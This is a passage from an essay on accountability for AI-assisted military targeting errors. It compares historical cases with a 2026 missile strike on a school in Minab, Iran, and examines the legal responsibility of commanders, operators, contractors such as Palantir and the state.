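The Mark 14 fits Elish's argument very well, since captains lost their commands over a fault they had no means to correct. The *Vincennes* fits it only in part. The crew took most of the public blame, but the navy did not punish them. The air warfare coordinator also could have checked the correct height, but had less than two minutes to notice that the reports were wrong. Elish does not excuse every operator, and accepts that the plant's staff contributed to the meltdown. A fair inquiry should ask whether the person had the information, time and authority to act differently, and then who arranged the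 work that way.

Organisations can also do the reverse and blame software for decisions that people made. If a headquarters says that AI chose the target, readers may not ask who supplied the old data, who cut the staff or who set the pace of the campaign.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The press has reported that at least 123 of the dead were children.

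The fullest account of the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which relied on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises its findings as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The title mentions only AI, and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed any of these causes. Newsweek's account of the war adds that the military ignored warnings. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

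Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Its statement and Bloomberg's report could both be right. If a database still listed the building as military, the software could have processed the entry correctly and proposed a school as a target. Whether that is a fault in the software depends on whether it should have flagged the entry's age.

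David Petraeus, a retired American general, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that would do little to establish who is to blame. An officer who saw a building labelled as a barracks, with no date on the label and hundreds of other targets waiting, could have made the final decision without any real chance to discover the mistake. The officer would share more of the blame if he had dismissed a warning.

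The Jerusalem Post reported in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that the military began an investigation in March and interviewed people involved in the strike. The article also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. The findings would need to include the date of the last image anyone checked, what Maven displayed, who received the warnings and how long the approving officer had to decide.

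The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its targeting process and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help if the verifying program compares the target with recent images, but not if it reads the same outdated database as the program it checks.

### Commander, operator, developer and state

Courts cannot punish software, so the legal argument is about which people or institutions should answer for what it does. Commanders can be guilty of a war crime for ordering an attack on civilians. The laws of war also require them to do everything feasible to check a target, but failing to do so is not automatically a crime. A reasonable mistake is a defence, and prosecutors usually have to prove that they intended to attack civilians, although some judges have accepted recklessness.

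Commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. This rule fits software poorly, because a program that mislabels a school has not committed a crime. Recklessness is a more promising basis for prosecution. A commander who had seen tests in which a program often confused schools with barracks, and still let it run without independent checks, would find it hard to claim an honest mistake. Test records could therefore be used as evidence against a commander as well as in the commander's defense.

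An operator must refuse an order that is clearly illegal, and he answers for what he knowingly does. But an analyst who passes on a plausible label has usually broken no criminal law. His superiors can still discipline him for carelessness, which requires much less proof than a war crime. This helps explain how junior staff can be blamed even when their superiors made the larger mistakes.

American law makes it hard to sue the companies that supply weapons. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, decided a week before the *Vincennes* fired, the Supreme Court protected military contractors on three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the contractor must have warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. Families of people killed on Flight 655 later sued the government and companies that had helped build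 Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because they arose from combat.

The conditions in *Boyle* are easier to apply to a firing pin than to a program that has learned from examples, because nobody can specify precisely how such a program will label every building. The duty to warn is easier to apply to such software. A company that knows its software fails on old images should have to tell the military, and should lose its protection if it does not.

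Several companies may also supply parts of one system. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A developer without access to the military's records may be unable to find its own mistake, let alone answer for it.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer or machine caused the error. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice, agreeing to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. Holding the state responsible is the most practical route for victims' families, since they do not have to show who misread a console or wrote the faulty code. For the same reason, a state can pay without explaining what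 went wrong, so compensation for Minab would not replace publishing the inquiry.
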